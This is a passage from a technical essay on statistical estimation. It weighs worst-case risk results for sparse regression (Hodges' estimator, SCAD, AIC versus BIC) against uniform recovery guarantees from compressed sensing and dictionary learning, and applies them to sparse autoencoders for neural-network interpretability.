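| True mean | 10,000 observations | 1,000,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 25 | 1 |
| 0.08 | 63 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The pointwise guarantee is that the scaled error eventually reaches 1 for every non-zero mean. For a mean of 0.02, this happens only after $N$ passes 6.25 million, where the cutoff falls below 0.02. The largest scaled error over all means, however, grows from about 69 with 10,000 observations (at a mean near 0.088) to about 860 with a million (at a mean near 0.030). In the worst case, this estimator is therefore about as accurate with a million observations as the sample average is with 1,200.

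A version of Hodges' estimator that halves small averages instead of replacing them with 0 has the same defect. *On the Role of Fisher Information, Variance and Asymptotics in Statistical Inference* (Vos, 2026) calculates its exact error, which after scaling still peaks at 2.5 with 100 observations and at 6.0 with 1,000. Vos also argues that the low variance at zero is not a real gain. The halved estimate has a quarter of the average's variance, but its expected value also changes only half as fast as the true mean. On a measure of information that divides the square of that rate by the variance, the halving estimator equals the average at zero and scores lower near the cutoff.

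Hodges devised the example in 1951 as a counterexample to Ronald Fisher's claim that no estimator with a normal limiting distribution could have a smaller limiting variance than maximum likelihood. Le Cam then showed that, in regular models with one parameter, an estimator can beat Fisher's bound only on a set of measure zero. *Superefficiency from the Vantage Point of Computability* (Vovk, 2008) shows that for computable estimators this set is even countable. However, the coefficient vectors with at least one exact zero also have measure zero, and these are the vectors sparse regression is meant to find. A defender of superefficiency can therefore reasonably reply that the gain occurs at the points that matter, so the objection has to concern the points near them.

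### Leeb and Pötscher's theorem

Leeb and Pötscher prove that the same failure affects every sparsity-tuned estimator in linear regression, meaning every estimator that sets truly zero coefficients to exactly zero with probability tending to one. They keep the number of predictors $p$ fixed, assume that the predictors do not become collinear as $N$ grows, and allow any noise distribution with finite variance and a sufficiently smooth density. For any non-negative loss function $\ell$,

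$$\sup_{\beta \in \mathbb{R}^p} \mathbb{E}_\beta\Big[\ell\big(\sqrt N(\hat\beta - \beta)\big)\Big] \;\longrightarrow\; \sup_{u \in \mathbb{R}^p} \ell(u).$$

The left side is the maximal risk, with errors measured in units of $1/\sqrt N$, and the right side is the largest value the loss can take. For squared error the right side is infinite, whereas the scaled risk of least squares stays bounded. The worst case is also bad under a bounded loss. If the loss is 1 when the estimate is off by more than ten units and 0 otherwise, the maximal risk tends to 1, so in large samples there is always some $\beta$ at which an error that large is almost certain.

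The proof is short. Take any vector $u$ and let the true coefficients be $\beta_N = -u/\sqrt N$, which shrink as $N$ grows. On every dataset for which the estimator returns zero for all coefficients, the scaled error $\sqrt N(0 - \beta_N)$ is exactly $u$ and the loss is $\ell(u)$. Counting only those datasets gives

$$\sup_\beta \mathbb{E}_\beta\Big[\ell\big(\sqrt N(\hat\beta-\beta)\big)\Big] \;\ge\; \ell(u)\,\Pr\nolimits_{\beta_N}(\hat\beta = 0).$$

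If the true coefficients were all zero, sparsity tuning would make the probability of returning zero tend to one. The proof uses contiguity to extend this result to coefficients equal to $\beta_N$. One sequence of distributions is contiguous to another if every sequence of events whose probability tends to zero under the second also has probability tending to zero under the first.

The case of one predictor with variance one and normal noise shows why contiguity holds. Measured in standard errors, the least-squares estimate is normally distributed, with mean zero if the coefficient is zero and mean $c$ if the coefficient is $c$ standard errors. This is true for every $N$, so more data do not make the two cases easier to distinguish. If an estimator returns a non-zero value with probability 0.001 when the coefficient is zero, comparison with the most powerful test shows that it does so at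 most 14% of the time when the coefficient is two standard errors. If the first probability drops to one in a million, the second is at most 0.3%. An estimator whose false positive rate goes to zero therefore also stops detecting coefficients of this size.

Therefore $\Pr_{\beta_N}(\hat\beta = 0)$ tends to one and the lower bound tends to $\ell(u)$. Since $u$ was arbitrary, the maximal risk approaches the supremum of the loss.

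The divergence still occurs when the class is restricted to sparse vectors. For squared error, $u$ can point along a single axis, so $\beta_N$ has one small non-zero coefficient and $p-1$ zeros. Leeb and Pötscher find the same divergence near any $\beta$ with at least one zero coefficient, so the bad vectors don't all lie near the origin. For example, one can have three large coefficients and a small one.

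The error can also spread to coefficients that the method always keeps. Suppose that $a_1$ and $a_2$ have variance one and a correlation of 0.6, and that the method drops $a_2$, whose true coefficient is $4/\sqrt N$. The least-squares estimate for $a_1$ is then biased by $0.6 \times 4/\sqrt N = 2.4/\sqrt N$. Leeb and Pötscher report from their earlier work that the maximal scaled error of such coefficients also diverges when they are estimated after consistent model selection.

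For estimators of Hodges' type, *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* proves a stronger result without using contiguity. These estimators return either 0 or a value beyond the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.1 and the true value is 0.05, the error is at least 0.05 on every dataset, which is five standard errors for 10,000 observations. The argument depends on the jump at the cutoff, so it does not apply to SCAD, which is continuous in the data.

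The same paper objects to calling oracle estimators a simple return of Hodges' estimator, because the original sets either all coefficients to zero or none. But the paper also constructs a version that can set each coefficient to zero separately and has the oracle property. This version fails near every set of vectors that share a zero coordinate, so the correction, if anything, broadens the criticism.

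### How badly SCAD does

Leeb and Pötscher measured the size of the problem for SCAD on Fan and Li's linear example, which has eight correlated predictors, $\sigma = 1$ and true coefficients $(3, 1.5, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0)$. Fan and Li had simulated only these coefficients. Leeb and Pötscher added $\gamma/\sqrt N$ to each of the five zeros and varied $\gamma$ from 0 to 8 in small steps, using sample sizes $N$ of 60, 120, 240, 480 and 960. They simulated 500 datasets for each combination of $\gamma$ and $N$. They chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation from a range that grows relative to $1/\sqrt N$, as sparsity tuning requires.

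At $\gamma = 0$, SCAD had lower error than least squares, in line with Fan and Li's result. Over a wide range of other values, its error was higher. At the worst $\gamma$, SCAD's error was about twice that of least squares when there were 60 observations and about three times when there were 960. The worst $\gamma$ also moved farther from zero as the sample grew. A variant set two of the five zero coefficients to $\gamma/\sqrt N$ and the other three to a tenth of that. The error then had two peaks, at $\gamma$ around 5 and around 40. Each peak occurred where the coefficients in one of the two groups were four or five times $1/\sqrt N$, or roughly three to four standard errors. With 960 observations, that is a coefficient of about 0.15.

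Larger values of $\lambda$ improved SCAD's result at $\gamma = 0$ but raised its peak. Leeb and Pötscher also ran SCAD with Fan and Li's original range for $\lambda$, which does not satisfy the conditions for sparsity. The worst-case disadvantage was again about a factor of two, but it did not grow with the sample size. Sparsity tuning therefore accounts for the growth, though SCAD does worse than least squares in the worst case even without it.

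SCAD's factor of three is much smaller than the factor of 63 for Hodges' estimator because SCAD's cutoff was lower. Dropping a coefficient just below the cutoff adds roughly the square of the cutoff to the squared error. Cross-validation kept SCAD's $\lambda$ within a few multiples of $1/\sqrt N$, while the cutoff of Hodges' estimator is already at ten standard errors with 10,000 observations.

### How much the theorem rules out

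The theorem concerns error multiplied by a power of the sample size. Without that scaling, the maximal squared error of Hodges' estimator over all true means is about 0.007 for 10,000 observations and 0.0009 for a million. This maximum still falls as the sample grows, though like $1/\sqrt N$, which is slower than the $1/N$ of the sample average. Someone with a million observations who needs to know the mean only to within 0.05 can use Hodges' estimator without worry.

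The analysis also fixes the number of predictors while the sample grows, so it does not cover cases with more predictors than observations. Leeb and Pötscher expect some shrinkage to help when there are many predictors relative to the sample size. They object only to shrinking by setting coefficients exactly to zero when the aim is accurate estimation.

The theorem does not apply to estimators that are not tuned to sparsity, such as least squares. It also does not apply to selection by AIC followed by least squares, because AIC keeps an irrelevant predictor with a probability that does not go to zero as the sample grows. The remaining question is whether a method can avoid the bad worst case and still identify the right model.

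### Yang's conflict between identification and estimation

*Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* (Yang, 2005) proves that no model selection method can be both consistent and minimax-rate optimal for estimating the regression function. A method is consistent if the probability that it picks the true model tends to one. It is minimax-rate optimal if its maximal risk falls at the same rate as the smallest maximal risk that any method can achieve. BIC is consistent, and AIC is minimax-rate optimal. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) calls this conflict the AIC–BIC dilemma.

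*Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (Casella and Consonni, 2009) criticizes the result but gives the clearest account of its proof. With a single predictor and a positive coefficient, the best selector keeps the predictor when its estimate exceeds some number $T_N$ of standard errors. Consistency requires $T_N \to \infty$, because with a bounded cutoff the probability of keeping an irrelevant predictor would never vanish. If the true coefficient is $T_N/2$ standard errors, the estimate must come out at least $T_N/2$ standard errors too high to pass the cutoff. This becomes less likely as $T_N$ grows, so the selector almost always drops the predictor. The scaled squared error is then about $T_N^2/4$, which grows without limit.

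How fast it grows depends on the method. The table compares four rules for estimating a single coefficient with normal noise of known variance. Errors are scaled so that least squares has an error of 1.

| Rule | Cutoff in standard errors, $N = 10^4$ | Error at a true zero, $N = 10^4$ | Worst error, $N = 10^4$ | Worst error, $N = 10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AIC | 1.4 | 0.57 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
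| BIC | 3.0 | 0.03 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| Hodges | 10 | 0 | 69 | 860 |

The theorems put BIC and Hodges' estimator in the same class, but BIC's worst-case error grows only like $\log N$. With 10,000 observations, BIC has a fivefold error at the worst coefficient but almost no error at a true zero. Many people would accept that tradeoff if they expected many true zeros.

The conflict also arises without labels. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) considers data from a mixture with either one or two components. A selector with an AIC-like penalty achieves the minimax risk, but the worst-case risk of a selector with a BIC-like penalty exceeds it by an unbounded factor.

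Several proposals try to avoid the dilemma. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) averages over models instead of choosing one, and claims the best of both methods "at least in some cases". *Model Selection Techniques* (2018), which Yang co-wrote, describes a "bridge criterion" that penalises small models as heavily as BIC does and larger ones more lightly. It reports simulations with time series of 500 observations, where a predictive efficiency of 1 is best. When the true model was among the candidates, the bridge criterion scored 0.93, against 0.99 for BIC and 0.78 for AIC. In a case where it was not, the bridge criterion scored 0.76, against 0.56 for BIC and 0.77 for AIC.

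These results are consistent with Yang's theorem, which rules out a guarantee that holds uniformly across data sources. The bridge criterion is guaranteed to be efficient only in the limit, as the sample from a fixed source grows.

### Are the bad coefficients pathological?

Casella and Consonni accept Yang's mathematics but call the coefficients behind it "extreme, even pathological". A true coefficient does not shrink as the data accumulate, let alone in step with the cutoff of the method in use. If the coefficient is the cutoff times any fixed number greater than one, instead of half the cutoff, a consistent selector finds it with probability tending to one, and the selector's error beats the minimax rate.

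Casella and Consonni add an argument from the theory of hypothesis tests. Statisticians usually compare tests at alternatives of size $r/\sqrt N$ with $r$ fixed, because much larger alternatives are too easy to detect and much smaller ones are impossible to detect. Yang's coefficients are in the easily detected range, since a test designed for them would have vanishing error. At $r/\sqrt N$, the scaled error of a consistent selector tends to $r^2$, which is finite. They conclude that consistency and the minimax rate are compatible if one excludes the pathological coefficients.

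The maximal risk grows without bound as $N$ increases, even though the limit $r^2$ is finite for each $r$. The limit is 100 for $r = 10$ and 10,000 for $r = 100$. For any proposed bound, we can choose an $r$ whose square exceeds it, and the maximal risk is then above that bound for all large $N$. Leeb and Pötscher's theorem therefore does not require any single $r$ to produce an infinite error.

The point about easy alternatives seems to count against the selector. When the true mean is 0.08, the data contain overwhelming evidence that the mean is not zero, but Hodges' estimator discards that evidence because its cutoff is so high. A test with a lower cutoff would have detected the non-zero mean.

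Real coefficients stay fixed as the sample grows, but the cutoff shrinks, so every non-zero coefficient is just below it at some sample size. When the true mean is 0.08, Hodges' estimator is worse than the sample average from about 150 observations to about 50,000. With BIC, the disadvantage for the same coefficient is nearly gone by 5,000. In a problem with thousands of coefficients of many different sizes, some will probably be in the bad range at any sample size. Their number has to be measured, and if it is small, Casella and Consonni are right that the worst case has little practical importance.

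*Model Selection Techniques* concedes that the maximal risk of oracle estimators diverges, but warns against giving uniformity too much weight, because analysts would then have to keep variables of little use and could not settle on a simple model. Its example is a medical team choosing genes for expensive follow-up experiments. BIC keeps the team from following up genes with weak statistical support, while AIC may recommend several whose effects are too small to be certain. However, the overview recommends AIC as the safer choice for prediction against an adversarial nature.

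This defence changes the aim from estimating coefficients to deciding which ones matter. That aim is legitimate, but sparsity tuning is not automatically good at it either. With 10,000 observations, Hodges' estimator usually treats a mean of 0.08 as zero. With 100,000, it almost always keeps the same mean, because the cutoff has fallen to 0.056. Whether an effect of 0.08 is worth following up cannot depend on the sample size in this way. A team that considers effects below 0.1 unimportant would do better to state that limit openly.

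*On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* points out that the construction that makes an estimator superefficient at zero can also make it superefficient at 0.3 or any other value. Analysts who chose different values would get different estimates with the same theoretical justification. In sparse regression, zero is special because a zero coefficient means that the label does not depend on that predictor once the others are known. But this is a reason to favour zero only if many coefficients are exactly zero rather than merely small.

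### Removing the bad region with a minimum signal

Another reply keeps the worst-case standard but narrows the class of coefficient vectors it applies to. *Non-Concave Penalized Likelihood with NP-Dimensionality* (2009) proves the oracle property for penalties such as SCAD when the number of predictors is very large. The proof assumes that the smallest non-zero coefficient is much larger than $\lambda$, so no coefficient can lie just below the cutoff.

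Hodges' estimator with 10,000 observations illustrates the effect. If the true mean is either exactly 0 or at least 0.15 in absolute value, the estimator improves on the sample average at 0, where it has almost no error, without increasing the maximum scaled error, which is about 1 for both.

The reply is mathematically sound, but sparsity tuning makes the excluded region larger than it has to be. A mean of 0.05 is five standard errors from zero, so an ordinary test would easily detect it, but the condition has to exclude it because Hodges' estimator would miss it. BIC requires excluding a much smaller region, though that region still grows relative to the standard error as the sample grows.

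The user also cannot confirm the condition from the sparse method's output, which is zero both for coefficients that are truly zero and for those below the cutoff. With few predictors, the unpenalised estimates offer a partial check. If several lie between three and ten standard errors from zero, a condition that excludes this range is probably false. The check is less informative with many predictors. Among 2,048 irrelevant and uncorrelated candidates, noise alone puts about 93 estimates beyond two standard errors and five or six beyond three, so real coefficients of that size are hard to tell from noise.

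### The minimax rate for sparse regression

The results so far might suggest that sparse methods cannot have good worst-case guarantees unless one excludes small coefficients. For estimation and prediction they can. Verzelen (2010), in *Minimax risks for sparse regressions*, considers the class of all $\beta$ with at most $s$ non-zero coefficients, which may have any size. The minimax risk is the smallest maximal risk over this class that any estimator can achieve. For prediction with normally distributed predictors, it is of order

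$$\sigma^2\,\frac{s\log(p/s)}{N},$$

as long as $s\log(p/s)$ is small compared with $N$.

With 16 million candidates, ten relevant ones and 10,000 observations, this expression comes to $0.014\,\sigma^2$. An oracle that knew the support would have an error of about $s\sigma^2/N = 0.001\,\sigma^2$. Constants aside, the bound is about 14 times the oracle's error because the estimator has to search among 16 million candidates. The bound holds for every choice of the ten coefficients, including those for which a sparsity-tuned estimator fails.

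A simple thresholding rule shows why small coefficients do no harm here. Suppose that the predictors are uncorrelated with variance one, and that the rule drops every estimate below

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log p/N},$$

which is about the size of the largest noise term. If a true coefficient lies just below this level, the rule often misses it, but the miss costs no more than the squared coefficient, at most $2\sigma^2\log p/N$. Missing all $s$ of them costs at most $2s\sigma^2\log p/N$, which is close to the minimax rate. The rule may get the support completely wrong and still estimate the coefficients about as well as any method can in the worst case.

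This is compatible with Leeb and Pötscher's theorem because the rule is not sparsity-tuned. With $p$ fixed, its cutoff stays at $\sqrt{2\log p}$ standard errors as $N$ grows, so the chance of keeping an irrelevant predictor does not fall to zero. For 2,048 candidates, the cutoff is 3.9 standard errors. BIC's cutoff of $\sqrt{\log N}$ standard errors is higher only when $N > p^2$, or more than four million observations here. So when there are many candidates, a sensible cutoff is high mostly because of their number, and the extra height that sparsity tuning requires matters only in very large samples.

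Verzelen describes most of the procedures that attain the favourable rate as theoretical tools that are too slow for high-dimensional data. Convex methods such as the lasso are fast but have good guarantees only under restrictive assumptions about the predictors.

The rate also breaks down when $s\log(p/s)$ is large compared with $N$. The minimax prediction risk is then of order

$$\sigma^2\exp\!\Big[\frac{C s\,\{1+\log(p/s)\}}{N}\Big]$$

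for some constant $C$, so it grows exponentially with the number of relevant predictors.

Identifying the support, meaning which coefficients are nonzero, is harder still, because those coefficients must exceed a minimum size even below the point of breakdown. Verzelen proves that beyond that point, much larger coefficients are not enough, and no procedure can substantially shorten the list of candidates without risking the loss of a relevant one. His example is the search for the genes that interact with a given gene, with 5,000 candidates and about 50 experiments. He considers this problem extremely difficult for any method if more than four genes interact with the given gene.

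## The case that sparse features can be recovered uniformly

Small coefficients are hard to recover in sparse regression because noise hides them. Without noise, if we know the dictionary and it meets certain conditions, a single method recovers every sufficiently sparse code, however small its entries. Suppose the dictionary $\Phi$ has $m$ directions in $n$ dimensions, and call a code $s$-sparse if it has at most $s$ non-zero entries.

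### Coherence

The simplest guarantee uses the coherence $\mu$, which bounds the overlap between any two directions. Two codes produce the same activation exactly when their difference $h$ satisfies $\Phi h = 0$. Taking the inner product of this equation with $\varphi_i$ gives

$$h_i = -\sum_{j \ne i} \langle \varphi_i, \varphi_j\rangle h_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |h_i| \le \frac{\mu}{1+\mu}\,\|h\|_1 .$$

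So no single entry of $h$ can hold more than a fixed share of the total. If both codes are $s$-sparse, $h$ has at most $2s$ non-zero entries, and their shares must add up to one. That is impossible when

$$s < \tfrac12\Big(1 + \frac1\mu\Big),$$

so under this bound every $s$-sparse code is the only one for its activation. A coherence of 0.1 allows five active features. The pentagon, with a coherence of 0.81, allows only one, and its colliding codes did involve two.

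The same bound guarantees that L1 minimisation finds the code $x$. Let $x + h$ be any other exact solution. On the $s$ entries in the support of $x$, adding $h$ lowers the sum of absolute values by at most the L1 norm of $h$ on those entries, which is less than half of $\|h\|_1$ by the bound. On the other entries $x$ is zero, so adding $h$ raises the sum by the rest of $\|h\|_1$, which is more than half. Every other exact solution therefore has a larger L1 norm than $x$.

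Coherence is easy to compute, but the guarantee it gives is weak. When $m$ is much larger than $n$, the coherence of any dictionary is at least about $1/\sqrt n$, so the bound never covers more than about $\sqrt n/2$ active features, or about 32 in 4,096 dimensions. Most dictionaries do worse. For 65,536 random directions in that space, the coherence is about 0.1, and the guarantee covers at most five active features.

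### Restricted isometry

The coherence bound assumes that all the overlaps add up in the least favourable way. Restricted isometry measures groups of directions together instead. A dictionary is restricted-isometric of order $k$ with distortion $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\|x\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|\Phi x\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\|x\|_2^2$$

for every $x$ with at most $k$ non-zero entries. The order that matters is $2s$, because the difference between two $s$-sparse codes can have $2s$ non-zero entries. If the distortion at that order is below 1, no such difference maps to zero, so the codes are unique.

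For L1 minimisation to find them, the distortion has to be somewhat smaller. Levine states the theorem, which he credits to Candès, with the sharp constant from Cai and Zhang. If the distortion of order $2s$ is below $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, then every $s$-sparse $x$ is the unique minimiser of $\|z\|_1$ among all $z$ with $\Phi z = \Phi x$. A dictionary with suitably scaled random Gaussian entries has this property with high probability once $n$ exceeds a constant times

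$$s\log(m/s).$$

This expression is about 440 for 64 active features out of 65,536, and about 800 for 64 out of 16 million. The required number of dimensions grows almost in proportion to the number of active features, but only slowly with the number of possible ones.

This guarantee is worst-case over codes. If a dictionary has the property, L1 minimisation returns the exact code even when an adversary who knows the dictionary chooses any support and any strengths. No minimum signal strength is required.

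This result does not cover every dictionary, and training does not draw a network's feature directions at random. For a pair of unit directions, the distortion equals the absolute value of their inner product. A single pair of related features with a cosine similarity of 0.8 therefore violates the condition even for $s = 1$, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any $s$. L1 minimisation may still succeed, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the pentagon, for example, the distortion of order 2 is 0.81, but the coherence bound still guarantees that L1 minimisation recovers any single active feature.

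The condition is also hard to check on a given dictionary, because there are about $4 \times 10^{41}$ ways to choose ten directions out of 65,536. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, note that even deciding whether all $s$-sparse codes are unique is NP-hard. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a measurable substitute, which requires near-isometry only on the union of any two supports that occur in the data. The guarantee then covers only the activations the network produces, rather than every sparse code.

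### What noise adds

Now let $y = \Phi x + \xi$, where the noise $\xi$ has length at most $\eta$. Suppose that someone finds an $s$-sparse code $x'$ whose reconstruction is also within $\eta$ of $y$. Then $\Phi x$ and $\Phi x'$ are at most $2\eta$ apart, and restricted isometry gives

$$\|x - x'\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{2\eta}{\sqrt{1-\delta}} .$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and a distortion of 0.5, the error in the recovered code is at most 0.28. The same bound holds for every $s$-sparse $x$, including codes with the kind of small entries that make the maximal risk of Hodges' estimator large.

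As in regression, the uniform guarantee for the code extends to the support only under a minimum signal condition. A feature with strength 0.3 must appear in $x'$, since leaving it out would by itself cause an error above 0.28, but a feature with strength 0.2 can be missing.

In a network, $\xi$ contains everything that the features leave unexplained, so $\eta$ need not be small. But the bound covers the most damaging $\xi$ of a given length, and Garfinkle and Hillar say that random high-dimensional noise might do much less harm.

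### Arbitrary dictionaries

Without conditions on the dictionary, finding the sparsest vector that fits a target to within a given error is NP-hard, a result of Natarajan's that Foster, Karloff and Thaler (2014) cite in *Variable Selection is Hard*. They show that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, the problem stays hard even if the algorithm may both use more columns than necessary and miss the target somewhat.

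A short version of the proof uses set cover, the problem of covering a universe of elements with as few of the available sets as possible. Each set becomes a column of a matrix, with a 1 for every element it contains and a 0 elsewhere, and the target is the vector of all ones. A known construction turns any logical formula into such a collection of $p$ sets and a number $k$. If some assignment of truth values makes the formula true, $k$ disjoint sets cover the universe, and their columns add up exactly to the target. If no assignment does, any choice of nearly $k \ln p$ sets leaves some element uncovered, so any combination of that many columns has a 0 where the target has a 1. Stacking many copies of the matrix repeats this error and makes the total error large.

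A fast algorithm for approximate sparse regression could therefore be used to determine which formulas can be made true, which complexity theorists believe no fast algorithm can do. Foster and colleagues' main theorem uses a stronger assumption and allows even more surplus columns. They also extend it to targets with random noise.

The theorem shows hardness for the worst dictionary, but it does not establish how common hard dictionaries are. Foster and colleagues also point to conditions on the matrix under which the lasso or stepwise selection does well.

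### When the activations determine the dictionary

An interpretability researcher has to find the dictionary as well as the codes. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) ask when noiseless activations determine both uniquely, up to relabelling and rescaling. They assume that $\Phi$ satisfies the spark condition, meaning that no two different $s$-sparse codes produce the same activation.

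The argument is easiest for $s = 1$. Every activation is a multiple of one feature direction, and we assume each feature occurs at least once. Suppose every activation is also a multiple of one direction in a second dictionary of the same size $m$. Every $\varphi_i$ must then be parallel to some direction in the second dictionary. No two $\varphi_i$ can be parallel to the same direction, because they would then be parallel to each other, which the spark condition forbids. The two dictionaries therefore match one to one.

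For larger $s$, the activations with a given support $S$ lie in the $s$-dimensional subspace that the directions in $S$ span. The second dictionary has only $\binom{m}{s}$ possible supports, so among $s\binom{m}{s}$ activations with support $S$, at least $s$ must share one of them. If any $s$ of these activations are linearly independent, the directions in $S$ and the directions in that shared support span the same subspace. Intersecting the subspaces for different supports then isolates the individual directions. For example, the plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 in the line of feature 1.

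The proof does not assume a particular algorithm, so any method that reconstructs all these activations exactly, with $m$ directions and $s$-sparse codes, has found the true dictionary and codes. This is the strongest argument that a successful reconstruction has discovered features.

Hillar and Sommer describe the theorem of Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) as the most general one before theirs. It needs fewer activations, but it also assumes that the second dictionary satisfies the spark condition and that its codes are as varied as the true ones. A researcher cannot be sure that a dictionary from another training run would meet these assumptions. The table compares the sample sizes that suffice for 100 features with three active at a time.

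| Result | What it covers | Activations | $m=100$, $s=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein | alternatives that meet the extra assumptions | $(s+1)\binom{m}{s}$ | 647,000 |
| Hillar and Sommer, random codes | any one dictionary fixed in advance | $(s+1)\binom{m}{s}$ | 647,000 |
| Hillar and Sommer, constructed codes | every dictionary with the spark condition | $s\binom{m}{s}^2$ | 78 billion |
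| Garfinkle and Hillar, constructed codes | every dictionary with the spark condition, with noise | $m(s-1)\binom{m}{s}+m$ | 32 million |

The difference between a guarantee for one dictionary and a guarantee for every dictionary is again the order of quantifiers. Hillar and Sommer illustrate this with a number $a$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. With probability one, $a$ differs from any number fixed beforehand, but no $a$ differs from every number between 0 and 1. Their guarantee is uniform because they construct a single set of codes that works for every dictionary in the class.

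The sample sizes are impractically large for a language model, since $\binom{m}{s}$ is enormous for thousands of features. But they are only known to be sufficient, and in Garfinkle and Hillar's small simulations, recovery almost always succeeded with a small fraction of the activations their theorem assumes.

### Stability, and how supports must overlap

Garfinkle and Hillar prove that recovery tolerates noise. If a second dictionary reproduces every noiseless activation to within $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, each true direction is within $C\varepsilon$ of a direction in the second dictionary, after relabelling and rescaling. When only one feature is active at a time, $C$ is 1 divided by the smallest feature strength. If all strengths are 1, $\varepsilon$ must be less than half the distance between the two closest directions, because otherwise a single direction halfway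 between them could replace both. If those two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.98, $\varepsilon$ must be less than 0.1.

In general, $C$ depends on the dictionary, the supports and the codes. As two directions approach each other, the tolerated error shrinks to zero, even though the spark condition still holds. The noisy guarantee is therefore uniform only over narrower classes, where directions are separated by a fixed margin and the codes are varied enough.

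Garfinkle and Hillar also show that the data need not contain every possible support. A collection of supports is enough if every feature appears in the same number of them and is the only feature common to all the supports that contain it. For example, if nine features are arranged in a three-by-three grid, the three rows and three columns form such a collection, because each feature is the only one shared by its row and its column. These six supports are enough in place of all 84 possible triples.

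Their theorem covers dictionaries that are too large, but not by much. Let $r$ be the number of supports in the collection that contain a given feature. If the learned dictionary has $M$ directions, the theorem applies only when

$$M < m\,\frac{r}{r-1},$$

and it then guarantees $m - (r-1)(M-m)$ of the true directions. In the grid, $r = 2$, so $M$ must be below $2m$. If the features stand in a circle and the supports are runs of $s$ neighbours, then $r = s$, and for $s = 64$ the dictionary may be at most 1.6% too large. Nothing ties the width of an SAE to $m$ that closely.

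The dictionary can also be unique even when some codes are not. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six directions: the five coordinate directions $e_1, \dots, e_5$ and $v = e_1 + e_3 + e_5$. The supports are the pairs of neighbours when the six directions are arranged in a circle. Their theorem shows that all six directions can be recovered. But $v - e_5 = e_1 + e_3$, so this activation has two different 2-sparse codes even when the dictionary is known.

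### An algorithm with a proof

Proving that a dictionary is unique does not give us a way to find it. Most practical methods alternate between improving the codes and improving the dictionary, and they can get stuck in a poor solution. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) gives a method that avoids this when there is no noise and the dictionary is square, meaning it has as many features as dimensions.

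The $N$ activations form the columns of a matrix $Y = \Phi X$, where row $i$ of $X$ lists the strength of feature $i$ on every input. Because $\Phi$ is invertible, each row of $X$ is a weighted sum $w^\top Y$ of the rows of $Y$. The rows of $X$ are also the sparsest such sums. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, a row of $X$ is 5% non-zero, while a mixture of two rows is almost 10% non-zero.

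The algorithm looks for these sparse rows by solving

$$\min_w \|w^\top Y\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad r^\top w = 1 .$$

This is a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently. The constraint rules out the trivial solution $w = 0$, and the choice of $r$ determines which feature the programme recovers. Let $r$ be one of the activations, with code $b$. Substituting $z = \Phi^\top w$ turns the problem into minimising $\|z^\top X\|_1$ subject to $b^\top z = 1$. Roughly, the minimum puts all the weight on the largest entry of $b$, because that entry needs the least weight to satisfy the constraint. If $b = (3, 1, 0, \dots, 0)$, a weight of $1/3$ on the first feature is enough, whereas the second would need a weight of 1. The resulting $z^\top X$ is then a multiple of the row of $X$ for the strongest feature in the chosen activation.

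When all strengths are equal, no single entry of $b$ is largest, so Spielman and colleagues also set $r$ to the sum of two activations. If the two activations share exactly one feature and its strengths do not cancel, that feature has the largest entry in $b$. The algorithm solves the programme for many choices of $r$, keeps the $n$ sparsest linearly independent rows, and computes $\Phi$ from them.

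Spielman and colleagues prove that this method recovers the whole dictionary and all the codes with high probability if $N$ is at least of order $n^2\log^2 n$ and the average number of active features is at most of order $\sqrt n$. Ignoring constants, in 4,096 dimensions this guarantee allows an average of up to 64 active features and requires about a billion activations. The limit on active features is nearly tight for this method, which fails with high probability when the average exceeds the order of $\sqrt{n \log n}$. In their simulations in 10 to 60 dimensions, a variant of the algorithm solved almost every case, while two standard alternating methods sometimes got stuck even on very sparse problems.

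The guarantee is uniform over dictionaries. After the substitution, $\Phi$ no longer appears in the problem, so the probability of success is the same for every invertible $\Phi$, even one whose directions nearly coincide. But the theorem averages over codes, assuming that every feature is active independently with the same probability and that its strengths are symmetric around zero. By contrast, the L1 theorem for a known dictionary covers every sparse code but only well-conditioned dictionaries.

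A square dictionary also cannot represent superposition. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014) gave efficient algorithms for dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, but these algorithms require low coherence and, again, random supports.

### The argument for neural networks

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) apply these results to neural representations. They argue in three steps that we can recover the properties of the world that a network represents.

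Klindt and colleagues first defend the linear model. They cite a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues about data that a nonlinear process generates from hidden variables. Under certain assumptions, if a classifier reaches the lowest possible training loss on such data, its representation is a linear function of those variables. Klindt and colleagues also give an example from an image model, whose representation of a picture containing an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of its representations of each. They report that the effect was statistically significant over ten further examples and absent when they compared raw pixels.

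The second step is compressed sensing. If the representation is linear, the hidden variables are sparse and $n$ exceeds the order of $s\log(m/s)$, sparse coding should return the variables up to relabelling and rescaling. Because nobody knows the true variables of a real network, the third step checks the result indirectly, by measuring how well people can interpret it. In one of the older studies cited, people correctly picked the word that did not belong in a list 57% of the time for lists from ordinary word vectors and 71% of the time for lists from sparse codes.

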